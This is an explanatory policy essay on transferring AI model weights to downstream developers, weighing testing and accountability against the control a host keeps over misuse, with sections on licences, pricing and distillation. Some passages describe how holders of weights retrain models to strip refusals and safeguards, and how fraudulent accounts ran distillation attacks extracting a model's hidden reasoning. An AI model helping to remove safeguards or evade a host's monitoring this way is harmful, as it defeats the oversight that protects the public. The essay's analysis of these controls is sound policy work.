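# Transferring model weights to third-party developers as a safety measure: advantages, costs and the dispute over intellectual property

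## What model weights are and how other companies get to use them

In a model transfer, the company that trained an AI model delivers the model's files to another company, which builds a product on it. Most companies that build on someone else's model never hold the files. They send text over the internet to the company that trained the model, whose servers run it and return an answer. In *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), Alex Engler and Andrea Renda, then at the think tanks Brookings and CEPS respectively, proposed that the EU encourage the sale and transfer of the model itself for high-stakes uses such as hiring. Their proposal is contested, partly over safety and partly because the files are valuable intellectual property.

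The company that trains the model is the original developer. A company that builds its own product on that model is a downstream developer.

### Weights and the model object

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Software splits the input text into short pieces called tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers. It then multiplies these numbers by the weights and adds the results, through many layers, until it has a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish. During training, the original developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next token more probable. The weights stop changing when training ends.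 The file that stores them contains only numbers, with no written rules about job applicants or anything else.

The model object is the file or files that hold a trained model's weights and structure, enough to run it. Engler and Renda describe it as the result of running the training code on the training data, and they warn against confusing it with either. A company can receive the object without knowing what texts the model was trained on. The file list in Liu's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of an older model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives a fair idea of what the object contains. It has 62 numbered files of weights, which make up nearly all of the total size, along with a short configuration file that describes the structure, a template for laying out a conversation as text, a licence and some instructions for use.

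The size of a model's weights is the number of weights times the space each one takes. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's documentation page for the model, specifies a format of roughly 4 bits per weight, which reduces the total to 1,400 gigabytes. The actual download is about 1,560 gigabytes, according to the cloud companies Hyperstack and Lambda, and fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. It is larger than 1,400 gigabytes partly because the format also stores a scaling number for each block of weights.

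To run Kimi K3, a company has to hold its weights in the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the multiplying. Most of the weights are in 896 groups called experts. Only 16 experts are used for a given token, so each step involves about 104 billion weights, less than 4% of the total. But the selection changes from token to token, so the server must keep every expert in memory. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the model barely fits into a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, and it needs at least sixteen B200s.

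Smaller models need less hardware to run. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, needed at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced precision. The chips alone would have cost about $200,000 at early 2025 prices. It also mentions a model with 8 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. A downstream developer with one narrow task may well need only a model closer to that size.

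### A CV-screening tool under four arrangements

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and ranks them for employers. It has not trained its own language model, so it uses another company's.

The simplest way is API access. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. The company's software takes a CV, adds the job description and an instruction (rate this applicant's experience from 1 to 10, with reasons), and sends the text to the original developer's servers. The answer comes back within seconds, and the software uses it to rank the applicant on the employer's list. The company sees the answer and, with some APIs, the model's scores for alternative tokens. It can change the instruction and its own software, but it cannot inspect or alter the model. If the contract ends, the company keeps its log of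 requests and answers, but the tool stops working until the company finds another model.

The original developer stays involved in every use. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) write in *The value chain of general-purpose AI*, an Ada Lovelace Institute analysis, that the original developer can set conditions for access, log requests, identify patterns of misuse and improve its model by studying how customers use it. It also supplies the computing power, which the CV-screening company would otherwise have to buy or rent. Solaiman and colleagues add that the original developer can cap the number of requests and block a customer at any time. It can also replace the model behind the API with a newer version without notice, so the tool might rank the same applicant differently from one day to the next even if the company has changed nothing.

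Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. The CV-screening company might own 20,000 old applications with the marks recruiters gave them, and want a model that marks the way those recruiters did. Some original developers offer fine-tuning through the API. The company uploads its examples, the original developer's servers run the extra training, and the company's requests then go to the adjusted version.

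Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and efficient method, leaves the original weights as they are and trains a small correction to add to them. For a table of weights with 7,168 rows and 7,168 columns, about 51 million numbers, the correction is the product of two thin tables, one 7,168 by 16 and the other 16 by 7,168. LoRA trains only these two tables, which together hold about 229,000 numbers, less than half a percent as many as the original.

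Whatever the method, fine-tuning through an API leaves the resulting model on the original developer's servers. The CV-screening company has changed the model's behaviour, but only with the methods and settings on offer, and it still cannot inspect the original or adjusted weights. It keeps its 20,000 applications but cannot move the adjusted model to another host. The original developer sees everything it saw before and now the training examples too, so it can refuse data it objects to or withdraw the adjusted model later. Providers differ in how much freedom they give customers. Küspert and colleagues describe a range from access to outputs only to full freedom to fine-tune for a task.

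In a private model transfer, the original developer gives the CV-screening company the model files under a contract, which may be a sale, a lease or a licence. The company installs them on its own machines or on rented servers. It can then read every weight and record the intermediate results of the calculation while the model processes a CV. It can fine-tune the model by any method, remove parts of it, or, if it has enough chips, run a million test applications through it overnight. It can also copy the files with one command, even if the contract forbids it. The version stays fixed until the company changes it, and the tool keeps working if the original developer discontinues the model or goes bankrupt.

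Requests don't pass through the original developer's servers, so it learns about the CVs, the rankings and any later changes to the model only what the contract requires the customer to report. It cannot block a request or switch the model off remotely. To stop misuse, it can only complain and then sue, like any supplier with a signed contract, unless it has delivered a locked copy. A locked copy runs on the customer's premises, but technical measures keep the customer from reading or copying the weights.

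It is hard to say how common such deliveries are. In 2022, Engler and Renda treated the sale of model objects as an existing business. A few months later, Küspert and colleagues named API access and open-source release as the two main routes to market. They included selling copies of the weights for customers to install themselves in a separate list of "potential business practices", and said it was unclear how much companies would use those practices.

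The fourth arrangement is open-weight release, in which the original developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The same model can be available in more than one way. In October 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced that a further-trained version of Kimi K3 was available through the company's apps and API, and that the weights would follow. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, by November 5. The CV-screening company could then download the model and use it without sending its applicants' data to Moonshot's servers, as it would have had to do in October.

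The company can then see, change, copy and keep much the same things as after a private transfer, but under a public licence instead of a negotiated contract. The original developer is in a weaker position. It may never learn that the CV-screening company exists, and it has no customer relationship to end. If it takes the files down, copies already downloaded will still work.

Many companies lack the hardware to run a large open model, so they pay a hosting firm to run it for them. The CV-screening company would then be using an API again, but the host, instead of the original developer, could monitor its requests and stop serving them.

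### The seven value chains of Engler and Renda

Engler and Renda arrived at their proposal by way of a typology. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act assumed a simple chain in which one company, the provider, develops an AI system and another uses it. They found seven patterns in the market:

1. A company develops a system and uses it internally, for instance to assign tasks in its own warehouse.
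2. A contractor builds a system to order, such as fraud detection for a bank.
3. A company trains a system and sells access to it through an application or an API (restricted access).
4. A vendor sells software that contains the code for training a model, and the buyer supplies the data. Some American colleges set their tuition prices with software of this kind.
5. A vendor sells a product that goes on learning from its users' data, like the voice recognition in Amazon's Alexa.
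6. One developer trains a model and sells it to another, which fine-tunes it.
7. A developer combines several existing systems into one, as in exam-monitoring software that analyses video, sound and typing.

Restricted access, type 3, covers the CV-screening company's use of an API. The client submits inputs and receives outputs but cannot change the model, because the seller's software is closed. Engler and Renda's standard example is a commercial facial recognition application, which the client uses for the single purpose the seller built it for. A general language model fits this type less well. Its original developer sells access to a model that can summarise, translate or write code, and the client turns it into a system for sorting job applicants, a use that the AI Act regulates strictly. The client therefore chooses the high-risk purpose without being able to examine the model.

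In type 6, the second developer holds the model object. Engler and Renda give the example of a general question-answering chatbot that its first developer trained on broad data and a second developer retrains on insurance information. Unlike with restricted access, the second developer "has direct access to the AI system" and is free to manipulate it. A private transfer to the CV-screening company is also type 6. Engler and Renda placed fine-tuning through an API, which OpenAI was beginning to offer when they wrote, somewhere between restricted access and type 6. That still seems right, because the customer can adapt the model, as in type 6, but never possesses it.

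Engler and Renda's typology has no separate category for open-weight release. For general-purpose models, they treat selling the model object and publishing it as a single business model, which makes sense because they are asking what the downstream developer is able to do. But private transfer and public release carry different safety risks. A private transfer gives the model to one more organisation, which may misuse it or lose a copy through theft or carelessness, but which the original developer chose and has under contract. A public release gives the model to everyone with the hardware to run it, including people who intend harm, and nobody can recall the copies. If a privately transferred model leaks, the result can be close to a public release. Otherwise, evidence about open models applies only partly to private transfers. Researchers who strip the safeguards from a published model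 (the training and filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help) can show what a holder of the weights is able to do, but not how likely a recruitment-software company under contract is to do the same.

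## The case for handing the model to the developers who build on it

Engler made the case for transfer in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were negotiating the AI Act. The Commission's draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to require the original developer of such a model to manage its risks, document it, and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (2022), Engler argued that this would not work. He proposed that the original developer hand over the model itself to the developers building on it for high-risk uses, those the AI Act regulates strictly, such as hiring, education and medical devices.

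### From unforeseeable uses to a duty to transfer

The argument starts from the original developer's limited knowledge of how its model will be used. One language model may search legal documents, write advertisements, grade essays and detect abusive comments. Its original developer can improve it in general, but cannot guarantee that it will be accurate and unbiased in each of these jobs. The CV-screening company, for example, needs to know whether its tool ranks an applicant who took three years off to raise children below an equally experienced one who did not. That depends partly on the company's instruction to the model, the job description and the way its software turns scores into a ranking, none of which the original developer has seen. The original developer also has no say in whether anyone should rank applicants by machine.

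The argument does not assume that the original developer is careless. Engler and Renda had already written that even a highly responsible and well-resourced developer could not envision and document every use.

Engler next assumes that a company making a decision should have all the information it needs to scrutinise that decision, whether or not a machine helps make it. A company that holds the model object can devise its own measurements, use other AI models to attack it, remove parts of it (pruning) or alter it in almost any other way. Engler wrote that such checks are harder, and sometimes impossible, through an API.

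An API also makes testing expensive, because the customer pays by the amount of data it sends. Suppose the CV-screening company tests its tool on 5,000 CVs, each in 12 versions that differ only in the applicant's name or the dates of a career break. It has to pay for 60,000 requests, and pay again each time it rewrites its instruction or the original developer replaces the model. If it had its own copy of the model and enough chips, it could repeat the tests on the finished product at little extra cost.

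Engler concluded that an original developer that wants to sell its model for use in hiring, medicine, education or financial services should have to transfer the model object, by sale or lease, along with documentation of the data and the training. He expected original developers to object, because an API lets them charge continuously and keep tight control of their intellectual property. He thought the stakes in these fields outweighed that objection, since downstream developers would otherwise be using "AI systems they do not fully understand".

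Engler wanted the rule to cover every pre-trained model in a high-risk use, whether or not it was general-purpose. Legislators would then avoid having to define general-purpose AI, which they were struggling to do. A company that adapted an image generator to recommend clothes would face no new duties, whereas the Council's plan would have regulated the underlying model even for this use.

The argument is weakest where it moves from having a model's weights to understanding the model. A company learns nothing about the model just by receiving the weights, so the argument depends on how much the company can learn from tests and on whether it has the staff and motive to run them.

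### One responsible company

Engler added that the downstream developer can "fully bear responsibility" for the results once it has the model and its documentation. The two companies would not need to split legal duties, and regulators would deal with only one of them.

Transferring the weights would make it clearer who is responsible when a product fails. If a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects an applicant, the company that sells it can blame the model, and the original developer can blame the company's instruction. Neither can easily prove its claim, because each has seen only its own part of the system. After a transfer, the company has both parts and can no longer claim that it couldn't examine the model.

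Product law offers a partial precedent. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, cites a 1916 case in which New York's highest court held that the Buick Motor Company could not sell a car without putting its component parts through "ordinary and simple tests". Brown uses the case to show that responsibility can belong with a company further up the chain than the dealer who sold the car. But Buick also assembled the parts into a finished product, as the CV-screening company does, and it could test them because it had them in its factory. On that reading the case favours Engler, although no test of a language model is as ordinary and simple as testing a car part.

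Two weeks before Engler's essay appeared, ten civil society organisations warned the European Parliament that shifting the original developers' duties to the companies using their models would make AI systems less safe. Their open letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), argued that these companies generally had no control over the model. It added that even if they did, they would probably lack the capacity to process and understand it, and would not know the reasoning behind its design. This concern about understanding the model applies directly to a company that has just received the weights. The signatories did want downstream companies to take on duties specific to their own use, including human oversight, logging and additional testing.

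Engler could reply that a small company can hire the expertise. He and Renda suggested that smaller firms might rely on outside audits of large open-source systems, and an auditor could examine a transferred model in the same way. An audit would supply the missing skill, but a small company might still be unable to pay for it. Brown quotes the legal scholar Noam Kolt, who objects that shifting responsibility downstream "burdens smaller organizations with important duties they lack the resources to fulfil" and excuses the companies best placed to reduce the risks.

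Original developers may welcome such an arrangement. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Meta's Llama licences require anyone who takes the weights to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use. Engler and Renda themselves had warned that if the AI Act excluded general-purpose models, companies might design and sell them in ways that left the regulatory burden to their customers. The proposal in Engler's essay would let an original developer shift the burden in much the same way, provided it handed over the model files.

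A law could, however, require the original developer to deliver the model and still hold it responsible for faults that were in the model on delivery. This would meet much of the civil society objection, but it would remove the relief from regulation that Engler presented as original developers' benefit for giving up the model object. They would lose control of the model and remain liable for those faults, so they would have more reason to refuse high-risk customers altogether.

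### The milder recommendations of the CEPS paper

The essay refers readers to a paper on AI value chains that Engler and Renda published six weeks earlier, on 30 September. They are just as pessimistic about APIs. In most scenarios, they argue, a company building a high-risk system on an API would find it very difficult, and at times functionally impossible, to meet the AI Act's requirements. But they explicitly reject a ban. They want the Act to make clear that a company building a high-risk product on an API takes on a serious regulatory risk, and they offer legislators two ways to reduce that risk.

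The paper's first proposal is to require original developers to collaborate actively with downstream developers, before a product goes on sale and while it is in use. If the CV-screening company noticed after four months that applicants with foreign degrees were getting strangely low scores, the original developer would have to help find and correct the cause. The second proposal is to encourage the sale and transfer of the model object, with extensive documentation, as a voluntary best practice. Official guidance could specify what the documentation should contain, so that buyers would know what to ask for. The essay, by contrast, would make transfer compulsory and does not mention continuing collaboration.

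Collaboration is easier for original developers to accept because they keep the weights. But the downstream developer then depends on another company's goodwill and engineers, and may have to compete for them with thousands of other customers. The AI Act as adopted provides for only part of this collaboration. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the Act does not require downstream companies and the original developers of general-purpose models to share serious-incident information with each other, unless the model counts as a systemic risk.

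Some of Engler and Renda's other recommendations also aimed to avoid products that no single company can examine as a whole. They wanted original developers to list the intended uses, the uses they considered unsafe, and precautions for each. They also wanted the Act to discourage high-risk software built like the American tuition-pricing tools, because the vendor never sees the data and the buyer can hardly inspect the code.

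The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the paper. Less than four weeks after the paper came out, the institute was one of the ten signatories of the open letter, which evidently disagreed with the paper about who should carry the burden.

By February 2023, Engler had softened his position. In Brookings' *Early thoughts on regulating generative AI like ChatGPT*, he wrote that sharing the model "may be" the best case. As a middle ground, he proposed that original developers offer more testing functions through their APIs, at a lower price or for free. This would reduce or remove the fee for the CV-screening company's 60,000 requests without giving it the weights. Engler added that information sharing of any kind works only if the law also regulates the final product. Without a legal duty to test its tool, the company might install the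 model and never examine it.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Engler and Renda base their division of responsibility on the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi put forward in 1970. They describe this as the party that can most effectively identify and assess a risk and act to reduce it. Making that party responsible should prevent the most harm for the least expense. They consider separately at what stage a risk is easiest to detect and who is best placed to address it.

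In the CV-screening example, the cheapest cost avoider depends on the fault. Suppose the model undervalues applicants who write English as a second language, whatever instructions it receives, and 300 companies have built hiring tools on it. If each company spends €20,000 finding and correcting the fault, the total is €6 million. If the original developer can do it once for €500,000, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But suppose the fault is in the CV-screening company's own software, which discards everyone below a badly chosen score. The company can find this fault from its own records, while the original developer would have to study every customer's business to catch such mistakes.

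Engler and Renda describe a harder situation. The original developer knows the model thoroughly but not the risks of the finished product, while the company using the model can monitor the product and take precautions but lacks inside knowledge of the model. Neither is therefore the cheapest cost avoider for the system as a whole. Engler and Renda conclude that the two should share information and that the law should divide the obligations according to who knows the model best and who chooses the data that goes into it. Their argument supports cooperation, but it would need a further step to support transferring the weights.

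That step is that a transfer can make faults easier for the downstream developer to find. If a fault can be found only by looking inside the model, the CV-screening company cannot find it through an API, but may be able to with the weights. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each task to the companies with substantially greater access, information or capability than others, and so leaves tests that need direct access to the model to the original developer. After a transfer, the downstream developer would have direct access too. But it would still lack the original developer's training data and the engineers who made the design choices, and documentation only partly replaces these.

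Brown considers a hiring tool much like the one described here, fine-tuned through an API, and proposes the opposite arrangement from Engler's. Since only the original developer has the access needed to check the underlying model for bias, Brown would make it responsible for doing so and for passing on the results. Both writers want the company with the duty to have the access, but Engler would achieve this by giving the model to the developer building on it, which he thinks should have the duty. Brown's arrangement takes less work for faults that many products share, because one company does the work once. Engler's is better for faults that appear only in a particular use and that nobody can trace without examining the model's internals. How common those faults are is an empirical question that can't be answered from the cost-avoider principle.

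Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, agree with Engler that companies modifying a model may be unable to identify the resulting risks without enough access or information, and that the original developer cannot predict every modification. Yet they mostly favour placing duties on the original developer, which might include limiting what customers can change, and would regulate downstream developers directly only if needed. Once the original developer has delivered an ordinary copy of the model, it could enforce such limits only through the contract.

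### Commercial harms and proliferation harms

Everything so far concerns harm from products that companies build and sell, such as a hiring tool that discriminates. Engler separated these commercial harms from what he called proliferation harms, such as fake pornography of real people, harassment and disinformation, which arise because a model exists and is easy to get. Designing a model well gives little protection against these harms, because someone can make it abusive by training it further on posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse.

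Engler conceded that his proposal does nothing to prevent proliferation harms and, by encouraging the transfer of models, probably makes them "mildly worse". He accepted this because he believed no intervention in the model itself could prevent those harms. Governments and online platforms would have to deal with them through content moderation and laws like the EU's Digital Services Act.

The concession looks too small in light of his later Brookings article, which listed several things that companies offering models through an API can do about malicious use. They can filter the training data, adjust the model during development, review its outputs, monitor users and suspend repeat offenders. He expected these measures to be moderately effective at best, like content moderation. But after a transfer, the original developer can no longer review outputs or monitor users, which were two of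 the few defences he thought worth having.

His list of harms also dates from 2022. Williams and colleagues, writing less than three years later, were also concerned with cyberattacks and bioterrorism, where a single misuse could be far more destructive. "Mildly worse" still fairly describes the risk from a small model that does little except assess CVs, particularly if similar models are already free to download. For a model that can find serious weaknesses in other people's software, the accuracy of that description would depend almost entirely on whether the recipient keeps the copy secure.

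### Few replies

Hardly anyone seems to have responded directly to the CEPS paper's proposal that high-risk customers should receive the model. The paper's typology of value chains has drawn more attention. Küspert and colleagues cite the paper, and Brown relies on it heavily, but neither takes up the proposal.

Brown comes closest to supporting Engler's rule. He writes that downstream companies will need access to information about a model's data, architecture and weights to fix problems and meet their legal obligations. But information about weights could mean much less than the weights themselves, and Brown puts most of his trust in documentation. Küspert and colleagues take a position that conflicts with Engler's, although they do not direct it at him. They want requirements for design, quality and reliability to be the same however a company distributes its model, so that the law does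 not distort the market. Under Engler's rule, the method of distribution would determine whether a company could sell to high-risk customers.

Later writers have mostly stopped looking for one responsible company. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, credits Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh with showing that there is often no single entity that can legitimately be held accountable for an algorithm's conclusion. In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), reducing risk likewise depends on several companies and on timely information passing between them. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes allocating duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability, which puts some on the original developer and others on the companies that adapt and use the model. Engler's case does get some help from Teichmann's explanation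 that the AI Act relaxes certain duties for developers who publish their weights because they have given up direct control over what happens next. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that delivers weights privately.

The later proposal closest to Engler's is in *Position* (2025), which calls for a law requiring leading AI companies to publish small "analog" versions of their models. Outside researchers could use these to develop safety methods that carry over to the large models, while the companies kept their most valuable weights private. But Engler's proposal was meant to let the CV-screening company examine the model that ranks its applicants, and an analog would not allow that.

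## The case for keeping the weights with the original developer

A company can cut off a customer who misuses a model it hosts, but not a customer who has a copy of the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) built a general theory of deployment on this difference in the same year that Engler proposed handing models over. Hosting also lets the original developer charge for every use, which is a commercial reason to keep the weights. Because the safety and commercial reasons lead to the same policy, it is often hard to tell which one a company is acting on.

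### The powers of a host

A company that delivers a model's weights gives the customer information that people can read, copy and pass on, as well as the use of the model. If the company hosts the model instead, the customer gets only the use of it, an arrangement Shevlane calls structured access. The company sets the conditions of use, and the customer cannot escape them by altering or rebuilding the model. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that make DNA to order, which can screen each order for dangerous sequences because the customer doesn't have the equipment to make the DNA.

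Shevlane distinguishes two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can build them into the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests, or into the process for granting access, for instance by turning away customers who want to use the model for medical diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop customers from removing the use controls. Without them, a customer can retrain the model until it no longer refuses those requests.

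Shevlane argues that holding back part of the information doesn't solve the problem, because there is no amount a developer could release that would allow only the good uses. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The model was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it fully.

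Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, make the same case for today's models. Between them, the two papers give a host these powers:

- vet customers, and offer some of them more capabilities than others
- monitor requests and look for unusual patterns
- limit how many requests a customer can send
- investigate suspected abuse
- block a customer
- change the rules, or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful
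- update the safeguards for every customer at once
- retire the model

A developer that delivers an ordinary copy keeps only one of these safeguards, the vetting, plus any weaker substitutes it can write into the contract, such as a right to audit. Shevlane mentions that software keys that expire would let a developer end access to a delivered model, but he considers them less secure than hosting and calls control over local copies "an uphill struggle".

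Toh and Jain also argue that a developer evaluates one particular model before release, and the results may not hold for versions that other people make from it. If the CV-screening company fine-tunes a delivered model on its 20,000 old applications, the original developer's safety tests are little evidence that the fine-tuned model is safe. Fine-tuning through an API can weaken a model's safeguards too, but the host can then detect and reverse the change. Engler would answer that the company should test the fine-tuned model itself.

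Toh and Jain argue against publicly releasing the most capable models, but their proposal leaves room for some private transfers. They sort AI systems into three tiers by capability, autonomy, purpose and possible harm. In the middle tier, which could include a modest language model for ranking job applicants, registered users may download some models under conditions. The top tier requires logging and the power to revoke access, so even a trusted customer could not receive an ordinary copy of the weights.

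Companies that host AI models do intervene against misuse. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group used Claude in an automated system that rebuilt the group's malware whenever security software detected it. Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations the group had targeted. Anthropic could intervene because the group was sending its requests to a hosted model.

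Another case in the report is closer to a business customer's situation. Criminals obtained a company's API keys (the passwords that give software access to a hosted model) from the company's software vendors, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That delay shows that monitoring is far from immediate, but a host can cancel a stolen key, whereas thieves who took the weights could keep using them indefinitely. Anthropic, which sells hosted access, chose which cases to publish. The report shows that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but not what share it catches.

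Monitoring is much less useful against a discriminatory hiring tool. Every request contains a CV and every answer contains a score, so nothing in the traffic looks like an attack. The host would find the bias only if it compared scores across groups of applicants, and it usually has no reason to study one customer's product that way.

### Metered revenue and a one-off fee

Training a strong model still takes hundreds of millions to billions of dollars in total effort, according to *Latest open artifacts (#23)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Answering one more request costs very little by comparison. Developers that sell API access recover the training cost by charging more for each request than it costs them to run. A customer with the weights no longer pays that margin, and might also sell access to others or use the model to build a competing one.

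Suppose the CV-screening company processes 10 million applications a year, each using 3,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Its supplier charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which is the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. Each application then costs 1.5 cents for input and 1.5 cents for output, so the annual bill is $300,000. If serving these requests costs the supplier $100,000, it has $200,000 left for training and other expenses. The supplier would need 5,000 such customers to recover $1 billion in a year.

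To be no worse off, the supplier needs a one-off fee F of at least

F = T × (R − C) + p × L

where T is the number of years the customer would otherwise have used the API, R the annual bill and C the annual running cost. The last term covers the risk of losing control of the model: p is the probability that the copy reaches competitors or the public, and L is the margin the supplier would then lose on its other customers. Over three years, the first term is $600,000. If p is 2% and L is $50 million, both invented figures, the second term adds $1 million. The fee would have to be $1.6 million. (The formula ignores interest, which would lower the fee somewhat.)

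The customer would save $900,000 in API charges over the three years, but it would have to run the model itself. It probably can't keep its chips as busy as a host that serves thousands of companies, so its running costs might be $150,000 a year instead of $100,000. Its net saving would then be $450,000, so it would pay a fee of $1.6 million only if having the weights were worth another $1.15 million to it.

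Few recruitment-software companies would value better testing that highly. Rejected applicants might, but they aren't buying the model. This is a reason to expect few voluntary transfers even where transfer would benefit society, and it gives some support to Engler's idea of a legal duty. But even with a legal duty, somebody would have to pay the cost, or the supplier would stop selling to high-risk customers.

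The risk of a leak is no smaller when the customer is small. A company with 100 million applications a year would bring the supplier a margin of $6 million over three years, so the same $1 million charge for risk would add only a sixth to its fee. The risk also costs less for an older model, because the supplier has less business left to lose on it. The price is therefore most prohibitive for a small company that wants the newest model.

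A lease with yearly payments, or a royalty on each application, would let the supplier's income grow with the customer's business. But the supplier would have to trust the customer's figures or pay for audits, and it could not switch the model off if the customer stopped paying.

Competition also reduces what a supplier gives up by delivering a copy of the weights, because a supplier that has to match low prices earns a smaller margin. At the $3 and $15 that Moonshot AI charges for Kimi K3, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), the CV-screening company's annual bill would be $180,000. With GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it would be about $68,000, at the prices in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use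 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models.

### Licences with thresholds

Soon after Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, found seven providers offering the model on OpenRouter. Most charged the same as Moonshot. Developers that publish weights try to limit this kind of competition through their licences, several of which set special terms for large companies:

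| Model | Who the clause applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, April 2025) | Companies with over 700 million monthly users when the model came out | A separate licence, which Meta may refuse |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral, December 2025) | Companies with revenue above $20 million in the previous month | No use under this licence |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, July 2026) | Companies that sell access to models and have group revenue above $20 million over 12 months | A separate agreement before any commercial use |
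| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, August 2026) | Companies that sell access to models and have group revenue above $10 billion over 12 months | A security review by Z.ai before any commercial use |

The terms for Devstral 2, a model from the French company Mistral, also cover any model derived from it, according to Willison in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*.

Since Llama 2, Meta has required companies with more than 700 million users to get its permission to use the model. Fortune (2023) reported this rule at the time, along with a ban on using the model to improve other language models. Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) relaxes the ban, but anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. The user limit applies only on the release date, so a company that reaches 700 million users later does not need Meta's permission. If Meta terminates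 the licence for a breach, the licensee must delete the files, but Meta has no technical means of enforcing this.

Z.ai's licence is narrower than its $10 billion figure suggests. noze's *GLM-5.3* found that, apart from the review clause, it follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word. The clause covers companies that let third parties run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. It exempts products that use the model inside specific features. The CV-screening company could therefore build its tool on GLM-5.3 without a review, however large it became. A very large cloud company would face more uncertainty, because Z.ai decides what the review involves. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, add that the licence counts the revenue of "affiliates" without defining them, although Chinese law defines the term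 used in the Chinese version.

Z.ai calls this a security review, but a revenue threshold is an odd way to choose whom to check. A company with $10 billion in revenue probably has a large security department, while the clause requires no review of a small host with anonymous customers and poor security. Z.ai had good reason to worry about security, since according to its *GLM-5.3* model page, the model more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. But Z.ai has now published the weights for everyone. The clause looks more useful for bargaining with large cloud companies than for preventing attacks.

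Brand and Lambert report that Google and Meta have switched to the standard, permissive Apache 2.0 licence for their open models, while the leading Chinese developers have made their terms stricter. Meta distilled its first model under the new policy, which has 30 billion weights, from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). A developer can thus give away a smaller model and keep charging for the larger one.

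The clauses from Moonshot and Z.ai suggest that both developers worry more about other hosts than about companies that build products. A private contract could make the same distinction by allowing the CV-screening company to run the model in its own product but not to sell access to it. That would reduce the second term in the fee, if the company keeps to the contract and nobody steals the files.

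### Copying a model through its answers

Keeping the weights secret doesn't stop competitors from copying what a model can do. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions or tasks, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. A competitor can do the same through an API, without the owner's permission or access to the weights.

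In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to a Reuters report in The News. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000).

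The reported numbers then grew. In a letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges from April to June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic had named seven Chinese developers, and that one Alibaba operation alone came to 151 million exchanges. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that began in early July and extracted its models' hidden reasoning, which the models produce before answering and OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI linked part of the operation to Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used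 in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

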